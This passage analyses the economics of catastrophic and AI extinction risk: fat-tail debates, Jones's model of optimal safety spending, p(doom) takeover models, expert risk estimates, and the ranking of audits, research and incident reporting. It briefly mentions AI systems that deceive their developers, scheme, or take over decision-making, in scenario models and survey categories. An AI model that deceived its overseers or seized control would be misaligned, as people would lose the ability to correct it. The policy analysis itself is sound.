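Nordhaus examined economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half over a decade in 1.1% of cases, and the pattern roughly followed a power law with an exponent between 2.3 and 4.5, depending on the sample. He calculates that with an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility becomes infinite only if risk aversion is at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find. The threshold may be lower, because a risk aversion equal to the exponent is enough if declines in consumption follow an ordinary power law. Weitzman's risk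 aversion of 2 is close to the lowest estimated exponent, 2.3. Collapsing countries can also trade with countries that still function, which would not be possible after a global catastrophe.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, made a related objection in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). If marginal utility has an upper limit, its expected value is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed risk can deserve more money than a fat-tailed one. For example, if no loss can exceed 100, a hazard with a 10% chance of a loss of 50 has an expected loss of 5. A hazard with a 2% chance of a loss of 50 and a 0.5% chance of a loss of 100 has an expected loss of only 1.5, although its worst case is twice as bad.

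In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replied to Nordhaus's first critique that removing the infinity is easy but does not solve the problem. The amount worth paying becomes a large finite number that depends on where the economist puts the limit, and nobody knows where it belongs. Limiting the temperatures considered would not be enough, because the damage at high temperatures is also unknown. Weitzman points out that in Nordhaus's climate model, 10°C of warming reduces output by only 19%. The model's damage formula was meant for small temperature changes, and using it at 10°C almost guarantees that catastrophes will look unimportant.

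Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the infinite result comes from an assumption nobody should accept. But Weitzman's reply is convincing too, because a finite answer is not much use if it changes tenfold with an arbitrary limit. Nordhaus describes a practical test of whether the limit matters. An engineer deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings can plan first for earthquakes that strike once in 100 years, then once in 1,000, then once in 10,000. If the safe distance settles at about 100 metres, the rarest earthquakes don't matter to the decision. If it keeps growing, the engineer has to justify where the analysis stops.

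### Why the value of a statistical life does not scale up

Posner and Johnson both multiplied a value per life by the number of people alive. But a value based on small risks doesn't apply to large ones, because nobody can pay more than they have.

Weitzman values a life at very roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption. The second column of the table multiplies that value by the probability of death. The third column shows the share of consumption people would actually give up under his utility function, with a risk aversion of 2. That share is vq / (1 + vq), where v is the value of a life in years of consumption and q is the probability of death.

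| Chance of everyone's death | Value of life × probability | Share of consumption people would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 1,000% | 91% |

Multiplication works well for the first two rows and badly for the others. In the last row it implies that people would pay ten times everything they consume. The result also depends on the value chosen for a life. If it is 1,000 times yearly consumption, people would pay 83% of their consumption rather than 33% to remove the 0.5% risk.

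Posner lowered the value of a life from $5 million to $50,000 because he thought that for tiny risks, willingness to pay falls faster than the risk itself. Johnson objects that death is equally bad however unlikely it was, so paying disproportionately little to avoid a tiny risk is irrational. Johnson has the better argument, but his $30 quadrillion (six billion lives at $5 million each) is about 500 times the world's yearly output at the time, so it cannot be what humanity would pay to survive. The figure makes sense only when multiplied by a small probability. For example, if six billion people would each pay $5 to remove a one-in-a-million risk, they would pay $30 billion in total.

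Even that is too high, because the $5 million figure is based on American wages. At the worldwide value of $1.3 million from the earlier pandemic estimates, the same risk is worth about $8 billion, still 16 times Posner's expected loss. With that value and his other figures, the collider would be worth running only if the ten-year chance of disaster were below about 1 in 20 million.

This calculation still leaves out much of what people would lose. Wage studies measure the extra pay workers accept for risks to themselves, in a world where their children and their country carry on. They don't measure how much people would pay to prevent the end of all families and institutions, and future generations cannot pay anything. Weitzman describes the missing quantity as something like the value of civilisation, and thinks economists can at best estimate it to within a factor of ten. Anyone modelling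 how much to spend against AI risk has to choose a value for a similar quantity.

### Several catastrophes at once

Benefit-cost analysis normally appraises each project separately, assuming it is too small to affect the value of the others. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that separate appraisal fails when dangers are large enough to change how rich people will be in the future. In their main model, each catastrophe permanently reduces the world's consumption, and preventing it costs a fixed share of consumption every year.

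Suppose the world faces two such catastrophes, A and B. Removing either one costs 35% of consumption, and people would give up 40% to do so if the other danger remained, so each project is worthwhile on its own. But once A is removed, people would give up only 29% to remove B, which is less than it costs. Without A they expect a richer future, and the model gives less weight to losses to richer people.

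To choose correctly, the planner compares whole sets of projects and picks the one with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s).

Here B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1, where w is the share of consumption people would pay to remove a danger on its own and τ is the share it would cost to remove it. With η at 2, each B in the example is 0.67 and each K is 0.54. Preventing neither catastrophe scores 1, preventing one scores 1.67 / 1.54 = 1.08, and preventing both scores 2.33 / 2.37 = 0.99. Preventing one is therefore the best choice, and preventing both is slightly worse than preventing neither.

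Appraising projects separately works well enough when they are small. If people would pay 2% to remove each of two dangers, and removing each costs 1%, they should remove both. But small projects can add up. With 100 such dangers, under the same formula, the world does best to remove only about 50.

Extinction risks can interact in the opposite way. If two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of killing everyone, humanity has a 25% chance of surviving both. Removing one danger raises that chance by 25 percentage points, to 50%, and removing the second raises it by 50 points, to 100%. Removing one danger is therefore worth more if the other is also removed.

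### Rules for choosing without probabilities

Sometimes a committee is unwilling to defend any probability estimate. Suppose it has to decide what to do about a new technology that may be dangerous. The table gives invented net benefits in billions of dollars.

| Option | Technology is safe | Technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 100 | −1,000 |
| Safeguards | 80 | −50 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

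Under the minimax regret rule, the committee picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best choice the committee could have made had it known the truth. If the technology is safe, having no limits is best, so safeguards have a regret of 20 and a ban has a regret of 100. If it is dangerous, a ban is best, so safeguards have a regret of 50 and having no limits has a regret of 1,000. The largest regrets are therefore 1,000 for no limits, 100 for a ban and 50 for safeguards, so the committee chooses safeguards.

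The main objection is that a rejected option can change which of the other options is chosen. Suppose someone proposes a defence programme that would lose 100 if the technology is safe and gain 100 if it is dangerous. The best result in the dangerous case is now 100, which raises the largest regret for safeguards to 150 and leaves it at 100 for a ban. The programme's largest regret is 200, so the committee rejects it but switches from safeguards to a ban, despite learning nothing new about either.

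Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making to find options that do acceptably well under a wide range of assumptions. Analysts test every option against these assumptions, find where each one fails, and try to improve it. In the table, setting no limits has the highest expected benefit if the chance of danger is below about 2%, safeguards do if it is between 2% and 62%, and a ban does if it is higher. The committee can choose safeguards without agreeing on a probability, as long as it thinks the true one is between 2% and 62%. The method resembles break-even analysis, but analysts vary many assumptions together.

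The analysts would also vary the assumption about how well the safeguards work. If they work badly and the loss in the dangerous case is 500 instead of 50, they are the best option only when the probability of that case is between about 4% and 14%. The committee might then learn more by testing the safeguards than by arguing about the probability. The weakness of the method is that somebody has to choose the range of assumptions and decide what counts as acceptable. An analyst can make a ban look robust by including many scenarios in which the safeguards fail, and counting the scenarios in which an option succeeds treats all scenarios as equally likely.

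A strict precautionary rule chooses the option with the least bad worst case. The worst cases here are −1,000, −50 and 0, so the committee bans the technology. It would still do so if the chance of danger were one in a billion, or if the benefit in the safe case were 100 times larger. The rule also gives no guidance when every option could end in catastrophe, as when a banned technology might have prevented a plague. Weitzman, whose theorem supports some precaution, asks whether following a precautionary principle literally would "freeze all progress", and notes that proposed remedies for climate change such as nuclear power and geoengineering also have fat tails.

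Johnson sees the same problem in court. If judges stopped every experiment that someone called a threat to the world, anyone could block research too complicated for a judge to follow. He proposes that judges examine how trustworthy the safety assessment is, including how new the theory is, how complex the argument is, and whether the experts' careers depend on the answer. A committee can use the same inquiry to decide whether to treat a claim of "no risk" as a probability of zero, although the inquiry doesn't produce a probability itself.

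## Estimating how much to spend against AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to estimate how much of its income a country should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. He gives no weight to future generations and uses the value of a statistical life to estimate what people alive today would pay to survive, although this measure is difficult to apply to extinction.

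### Trading consumption for survival

In Jones's model, one person with an average income stands for the whole population. This person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. After T years there is a single moment of danger, when everyone dies with probability δ(x), which is lower the more people have spent. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

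Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of the life that remains afterwards, and β discounts it. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar consumed. Jones rearranges this condition into

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries an effectiveness of 0.01, so that 1% more spending lowers a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. A life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of average American consumption, at $56,000 a year. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its GDP.

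Effectiveness changes as spending grows, so the full model replaces the fixed 0.01 with a formula for the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

The initial risk δ₀ is 1%, and spending can remove only a fraction φ of it, which Jones sets at half. He chooses α so that spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. Spending a second year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that remains.

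If there are ten years to prepare, the best level of spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year. That adds up to 1.58 times annual GDP, removes two-thirds of the removable risk, and lowers total risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the results change when Jones varies one input at a time.

| Input | Baseline | Best spending at a lower value | Best spending at a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
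| Initial risk | 1% | 8.3% (at 0.5%) | 23.2% (at 2%) |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% (at 20%) | 20.8% (at 80%) |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 7.2% (at 20%) | 12.5% (at 80%) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% (at $5 million) | 20.2% (at $15 million) |
| Years until the danger | 10 | 16.9% (at 5) | 10.2% (at 20) |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the possible reduction in risk. Giving weight to one future generation the size of the present population raises the estimated best budget to 29.5%.

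Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, so it was hardly ever a small positive amount. The abstract of Jones's published chapter (2025), which has the same title as the draft, keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP is usually justified, but extends the period of danger from one decade to "the next decade or two". In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) still reports an average slightly above 8% and zero spending in about a third of runs.

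Some of these inputs have better support than others. Economists have estimated the value of a life from wages, and researchers have at least published opinions about the risk. Jones had no data for the two inputs that describe what money can achieve, and assumed a wide range of values for them.

### When the best spending is zero

A country should spend nothing if the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of survival. Jones approximates this condition as

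ξ × T × WTP < 1,

where ξ is the part of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates, T is the number of years, and WTP is what people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk. In ten years' time, an average life will be worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Removing a risk of 0.5% is therefore worth 0.005 × 120 = 0.6 years of GDP, which the model treats as equal to consumption. The left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If money were a fifth as effective, the left side would be 0.6 and the best spending would be zero. The same would happen if the initial risk were 0.1%.

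But the baseline spending costs more than its benefit is worth. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years costs about $88,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $25,000 if the remaining life is worth $7.5 million, as Jones assumes. In the March 2025 draft, he seems to count ten years of effect but only one year of cost. If all ten years of cost are counted, T drops out of the condition, the left side falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best spending at the baseline is zero. It would also be zero in most of the random runs. The same correction lowers the first estimate from 1.8% a year to 0.18%, or about $56 billion.

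AI safety could still be good value, because the corrected result depends just as heavily on the assumed effect of money. If spending were 100 times as effective as in the baseline, 0.1% of GDP a year for a decade would halve the removable risk, and the corrected model would recommend spending about 0.5% of GDP a year. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish this case from the baseline.

Break-even analysis calculates how much spending would have to reduce the risk to repay its cost, which avoids having to guess how much it actually would. With Jones's value of life and 340 million Americans, spending $1 billion a year for ten years breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 230,000. Spending 1% of GDP, or $310 billion a year, over the same period has to lower it by about 0.13 percentage points. The smaller reduction seems easy to achieve if any useful safety work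 exists. If the risk is 1%, the larger reduction would mean removing about an eighth of it.

### Ordinary benefit-cost analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures instead of a formula relating spending to risk reduction. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. The measures would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade, and Shulman and Thornley judge that they would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

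If 5 billion of 9 billion people died, each American would have a 5/9 chance of being among them. Reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US transport department's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test even if future generations are given no weight.

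The estimate that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about ours, and saying that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Both this figure and the 0.5 points they consider more likely are judgements.

Their result also has little bearing on AI, because measures against biological threats account for about 94% of the itemised costs. AI safety research and governance make up at most $10 billion over the decade. On the same cautious assumptions, spending that much is worthwhile if it lowers the ten-year chance of catastrophe by only 1 in 65,000. This calculation supports spending about $1 billion a year on AI, a tiny fraction of the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline.

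### Accepting some risk in exchange for AI's benefits

The calculations so far assume that somebody will build advanced AI anyway. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) presents an earlier model for deciding whether to continue developing AI at all, if it could make people much richer but might kill everyone.

Money alone does not justify much risk in that model, because extra consumption matters less as people get richer, while extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, quotes Jones as saying that if AI also halved mortality, the acceptable risk of extinction would rise from 4% to 25% or more. For example, suppose AI could extend someone's remaining life from 40 years to 80. Without discounting or any other benefit, a 50% risk of immediate death would leave the same 40 years on average.

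Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a much stricter answer. Their planner can refuse transformative AI, which would do every economically valuable task better than people, and consumption then grows at 1.75% a year. The alternative is to let AI take over the main decisions, which raises growth to 30% a year but may kill everyone immediately. With a discount rate of 3% and a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner should accept the takeover only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028%.) The same planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years later, because the years after that hold only 0.28% of total discounted value.

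The cutoff falls from 45% at a risk aversion of 1 to about 0.001% at 2. When risk aversion is above 1, satisfaction has a ceiling, and in the baseline people have almost reached it at today's consumption, so further growth would add little.

The cutoff also depends on how much a year of life is worth. The published cutoffs imply that it is worth about 430 times yearly consumption. Jones values the life of someone with 40 years left at 180 years of consumption, which is only 4.5 times yearly consumption per year of life. Putting 4.5 into Growiec and Prettner's formula raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 20%. A higher value may be reasonable for extinction, but a nearly hundredfold increase needs a separate argument, so the 0.28% cutoff is a poor guide to policy.

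Growiec and Prettner also estimate what the planner would pay to make AI safe. At a risk aversion of 1, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. With growth of 30% a year, people who gave up that much would regain their old level of consumption in about seven years, so the figure is less extreme than it sounds. But the payments begin when AI takes over, so the estimate doesn't measure what a government can afford to spend before then.

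### Where the probabilities come from

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so every estimate of the risk is an opinion. The largest survey that Jones cites questioned more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the averages were above 10%. The average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was a 5% chance in March 2026 that humanity goes extinct or nearly so by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 of those 5 percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century.

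Individual experts disagree far more. Growiec and Prettner report risk estimates of about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. These figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, a campaign to halt AI development. The same list gives 0.38% for "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting ordinary events.

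Growiec and Prettner's breakdown of the risk helps explain the disagreement. Suppose p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that its goals are harmful from the start, and p₄ that initially good goals go wrong later and nobody can correct them. The total is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each chance is 50%, the total is 19%. If each is 10%, the total is 0.19%, a hundred times lower. Surveying experts on each of these four chances separately could show where they disagree, but nobody has done so.

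All these sources have weaknesses. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, lists several possible biases in the survey, including the wording of its questions. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many questions are written from the perspective of people worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley say that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Metaculus may instead underestimate the risk, because forecasters would not survive to receive points for correctly predicting extinction. Forecasting elections well is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting something that has never happened.

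The table shows how much the disagreement matters. For each risk estimate, it gives the most that Americans alive today should pay each year for ten years to halve the part of the risk that falls in the next decade. The calculation uses Jones's value of life and assumes the risk is spread evenly until 2100. The estimates cover slightly different outcomes and periods, so the comparison is rough.

| Source | Total risk | Risk in the next decade | Most worth paying each year to halve it |
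|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Under 0.01% | Under 0.001% | $1.5 billion |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.05% | $60 billion |
| Metaculus | 3% | 0.4% | $470 billion |
| AI researchers, lower median | 5% | 0.7% | $790 billion |
| Ord | 10% | 1.4% | $1.6 trillion |

The highest sum is about 1,000 times the lowest, so a finance ministry can't get a precise budget from these opinions. But even LeCun's upper limit could justify more than $1 billion a year if that money halved the risk. Lashkari suggests a planner who distrusts all the probabilities could prepare for the worst one in a plausible range. That would usually mean spending more, though the result would depend on who chose the range.

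### Limits on useful spending and the cost of delay

At first, there may be nothing useful to buy with a large budget. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked in 2022 on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If 1% of American GDP, the lowest budget Jones usually recommends, were divided among them, each would get about $775 million a year. That budget would also have matched all AI investment in the United States in 2025, which Lashkari put at about 1% of GDP.

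Jones's formula includes diminishing returns, but not the years it takes to train researchers or the risk that a sudden, large increase in funding pays for irrelevant work, as seems to have happened with Alzheimer's research. These omissions are a strong objection to spending hundreds of billions of dollars next year, but a weaker one to a budget that grows steadily. Governments can also pay for things other than research, such as testing and secure computing.

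Some safety measures also delay AI's benefits, and the 2025 model does not account for this delay. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops, so it is hard to treat safety spending as a separate choice.

Suppose a one-year pause costs 10% of a year's GDP in lost growth. At Jones's value of 120 years of consumption per life, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.1 / 120, or about 0.08 percentage points. The reduction must be much larger if AI would also save lives. If 1% of people die each year and AI would halve that number, 0.5% of the population would die because of a year's delay. Counting every life equally, the pause then has to lower the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. This threshold is somewhat too high, because many of those who die in a normal year are old and would gain fewer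 years than the average person. Giving any weight to future generations would also favour the pause. The case for slowing AI therefore depends on how likely AI is to extend lives soon, which matters much less when deciding whether to fund safety research that doesn't delay AI.

### COVID-19 and asteroids as evidence of what people will pay

Jones supports his figures by comparing AI with COVID-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, so he argues that giving up a similar share of GDP could be reasonable to reduce an AI risk at least as large.

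The comparison is weak. Jones himself says there is little sense that the 4% was the right amount. The deaths occurred despite the restrictions, so the two figures don't show how many lives the lost output saved. Chevalier (2025) adds in *Existential AI risk* that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. A country that prevents human extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Jones can reply that his calculations use the value of a statistical life and would not change if he dropped the comparison.

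Chevalier prefers to compare AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She generously puts American spending on asteroid defence at $3 billion and guesses that it lowered by 0.0012 percentage points the chance of a strike destroying the United States within ten years. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million per life that Jones uses.

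A space agency's budget is poor evidence of what the public wants, so this may not mean that people value protection from extinction less than Jones assumes. Chevalier cites a survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not defend against asteroids. The budget is better evidence that governments spend little on unfamiliar dangers even when voters approve.

### Actual spending

Estimates of current spending on AI risk are much less complete than the models that recommend spending more. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about $50 million was spent worldwide in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, compared with billions on making AI more capable. They also cite a 2024 estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. Spending has surely grown since 2020, so the $50 million figure is out of date.

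If spending were now 100 times higher, it would be $5 billion a year. That would be less than a sixtieth of the 1% of American GDP that Jones considers a minimum, and a twelfth of what halving the risk estimated by superforecasters would be worth to Americans alone. But it would be five times the yearly AI budget on Shulman and Thornley's list, and more than LeCun's estimate can justify. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That is probably true for anyone who accepts a risk of even a few tenths of a percent and thinks more money would noticeably lower it.

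Private companies have little reason to close the gap, because each one pays for its own caution while everyone shares the benefit. Jones compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each AI company keeps racing because it expects the others to race anyway. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. Chevalier sees the same problem between countries. If the United States funds safety research, other countries can use the results without contributing. If it slows its own AI development, other countries may speed up theirs, which could cancel much of the gain in safety.

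## Choosing among AI safety measures

Once a government has decided how much to spend on reducing AI risk, it still has to choose what to fund. Suppose it has $300 million for the next five years and three proposals, all aimed at frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). The costs in the table are invented, and the last column is calculated as explained below.

| Measure | What it buys | Cost to government | Cost to companies | Cut in extinction risk that repays the total cost |
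|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | Grants for ways to detect deception by AI systems | $300 million | None | 1 in 11 million |
| Mandatory outside audits | Independent tests of each new frontier system before release | $100 million | $500 million | 1 in 5.7 million |
| Incident reporting | A public body that collects reports of failures and near misses | $60 million | $40 million | 1 in 34 million |

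The government could fund the whole research programme, or it could fund the other two measures for $160 million and spend the remaining $140 million on a smaller research programme. Officials can assess this choice with the methods they use for a factory safety rule or a new drug, but at almost every step they lack a number they need.

### The baseline and the outcome

Benefit-cost analysis starts with what would happen without a new measure. For incident reporting, that includes duties already in law, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares. The EU's AI Act gives companies 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New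 York has adopted California's definition.

A new scheme should get credit only for what these laws don't already cover, mainly near misses. The EU definition covers harm that has already happened. California's also covers cases where a system deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, but few other near misses. To estimate the scheme's benefit, an official would need to know how many near misses companies now detect but don't report. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording them.

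Officials then have to choose which outcome to count, and that choice can decide the ranking. If they count injuries, fraud and power cuts, they can value the harm with ordinary methods and check later whether it fell. Incident reporting would probably rank well on these outcomes. If they count only extinction, the value of incident reporting depends on whether small failures teach anyone how to prevent a very large one. The safest course is to report the two outcomes separately, because readers couldn't tell from a single total how much of it came from the more speculative outcome.

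### A test that every option passes

Break-even analysis looks attractive here because nobody knows the effect of any of the three measures on extinction risk. If each of 340 million American lives is worth $10 million, together they are worth $3.4 quadrillion. The three measures cost $1 billion in total, so they repay their cost if they lower the chance of extinction by

$1 billion / $3.4 quadrillion = about 1 in 3.4 million.

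Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the population is reasonable for a change in risk this small. The table gives the same calculation for each measure alone.

Almost any sensible measure might pass such a low bar, so passing it is little help in deciding which to fund first. If the research lowers the risk by 1 in a million and the audits lower it by 1 in 100,000, the research returns 11 times its cost and the audits 57 times. If the effects are swapped, the research returns 113 times its cost and the audits about 6 times. Both measures pass either way, but their ranking reverses.

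No experiment could settle which case is true. To detect even a much larger effect, such as a fall in the risk from 1% to 0.99%, a conventional trial would need about 15 million copies of the world with the measure and another 15 million without it.

A measure might also raise the risk. Research on how AI systems work can help companies build more powerful ones, and a clean audit might persuade a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose the research has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, it lowers the risk by 1 in 5 million, which passes the test. If the chances are 52% and 48%, it lowers the risk by an average of 1 in 25 million, which fails. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely enough to tell 60% from 52%.

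### Breaking an effect into steps

An official can make the guess easier to examine by dividing it into steps, as panels do when they assess energy research. For the audits, suppose there is a 2% chance in the next five years that a company is about to release a system capable of causing a catastrophe. Auditors would recognise the danger 30% of the time, and the company would then hold the system back in half of those cases. If 1% of such releases would lead to extinction, the audits lower the risk by

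0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000.

That is worth about $100 billion, or 170 times the cost of the audits. But if each of the four guesses is too high by a factor of three, the benefit is 81 times smaller, or about twice the cost.

Some of these steps can be studied. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that auditors miss risks when they can see only a system's outputs. It also describes audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. These arrangements would lower both the 30% and the 50%. A government could measure the detection rate by giving auditors systems with planted faults and counting how many they find.

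If the audits found 5% instead of 30%, they would still return about 28 times their cost on the original figures. The test therefore probably wouldn't change whether the government requires audits, but it could show that auditors need deeper access, or that the next dollar should go to research on detection methods. The other two guesses, about how often dangerous systems will appear and how often they would kill everyone, are much harder to improve. In February 2026 an MP asked the British government how adequate current risk modelling for frontier AI was. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the work of the AI Security Institute, a government body, but gave no assessment.

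### Asking experts to rank research

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with expert opinion. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people they invited, 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area they knew, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The "importance" statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. The "tractability" statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien's team multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

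| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as systems grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
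| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The exact order means very little, because the top area would have fallen to sixth if one of the three people who rated its importance had given it 3 instead of 5. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. The ratings better support the broader pattern, in which practical testing and monitoring scored well across several related areas and theoretical work on how machine learning behaves scored badly.

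Access control scores low partly because of the size of the grant. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this kind of security engineering needs larger, multi-year programmes. A funder with $300 million might therefore rank the areas differently from one with $10 million, a problem that also affected the Copenhagen Consensus.

Like the CHNRI scores used in health research, these ratings measure agreement, not benefit per dollar. Two experts can both strongly agree that an area would significantly reduce risk even if one expects a 5% reduction and the other 50%. The tractability question is about scientific progress, which may not make anyone safer. One respondent worried that the top-ranked area could also help companies make AI more capable, which might cancel its safety benefit. Respondents may also have favoured their own fields, but this can't be checked because the survey was anonymous.

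O'Brien's team deliberately left out governance, so their results can be used to guide spending within the research programme but not to compare that research with audits or incident reporting. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce risk, including both of those measures. Depending on the type of risk, 70–91% agreed that sharing incident reports and security information would be effective, and 62–87% said the same of outside audits before release.

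The ranges overlap, and the survey didn't cover cost. It also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would supervise them. Those assumptions rule out the most likely reasons an audit would fail.

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which summarises a 2026 paper written with RAND and others, reports separate rankings by importance and by cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective priorities were shared foundations such as testing protocols and incident response practices. The most important tended to need either deep technical research or action by governments or large institutions. Separate rankings are better than a single score because a funder with a fixed budget needs the cost-effectiveness ranking more than the importance ranking.

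### Which benefits the EU counted

Official assessments of the EU's AI Act contain almost no figures for its benefits, although governments have to assess both costs and benefits when they propose AI laws. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) reproduces the summary tables from the draft assessment.

| Effect | Figure in the draft |
|---|---|
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Not quantifiable |
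| More beneficial applications | Not quantifiable |
| Higher trust and legal certainty | Not directly quantifiable |
| Wider use of AI | Not directly quantifiable |
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 once, then €5,000–8,000 recurring, per application |
| Checking compliance | €3,000–7,500 per application |
| New public authorities | 1–25 full-time staff per country, and 5 at EU level |

"Not quantifiable" meant that a figure was impossible to calculate, and "not directly quantifiable" meant that calculating one would need far more data or many assumptions. Such a label fits some violations of rights, but it is less convincing for safety, because governments routinely put money values on deaths and injuries. By placing safety and rights on one line, the Commission avoided putting a figure on safety, which it could have estimated.

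Break-even analysis would have helped. Suppose the law covers 10,000 applications for ten years, the recurring cost is incurred every year, and each application has the highest cost in the table. Without discounting, each application costs €94,500 over the ten years, for a total of €945 million. At an assumed €5 million per life, the law would repay that cost by preventing 189 deaths, or about 19 a year, before counting any other benefit. Officials could compare that number with known accidents, which they can't do with a 1 in 3.4 million change in the chance of extinction.

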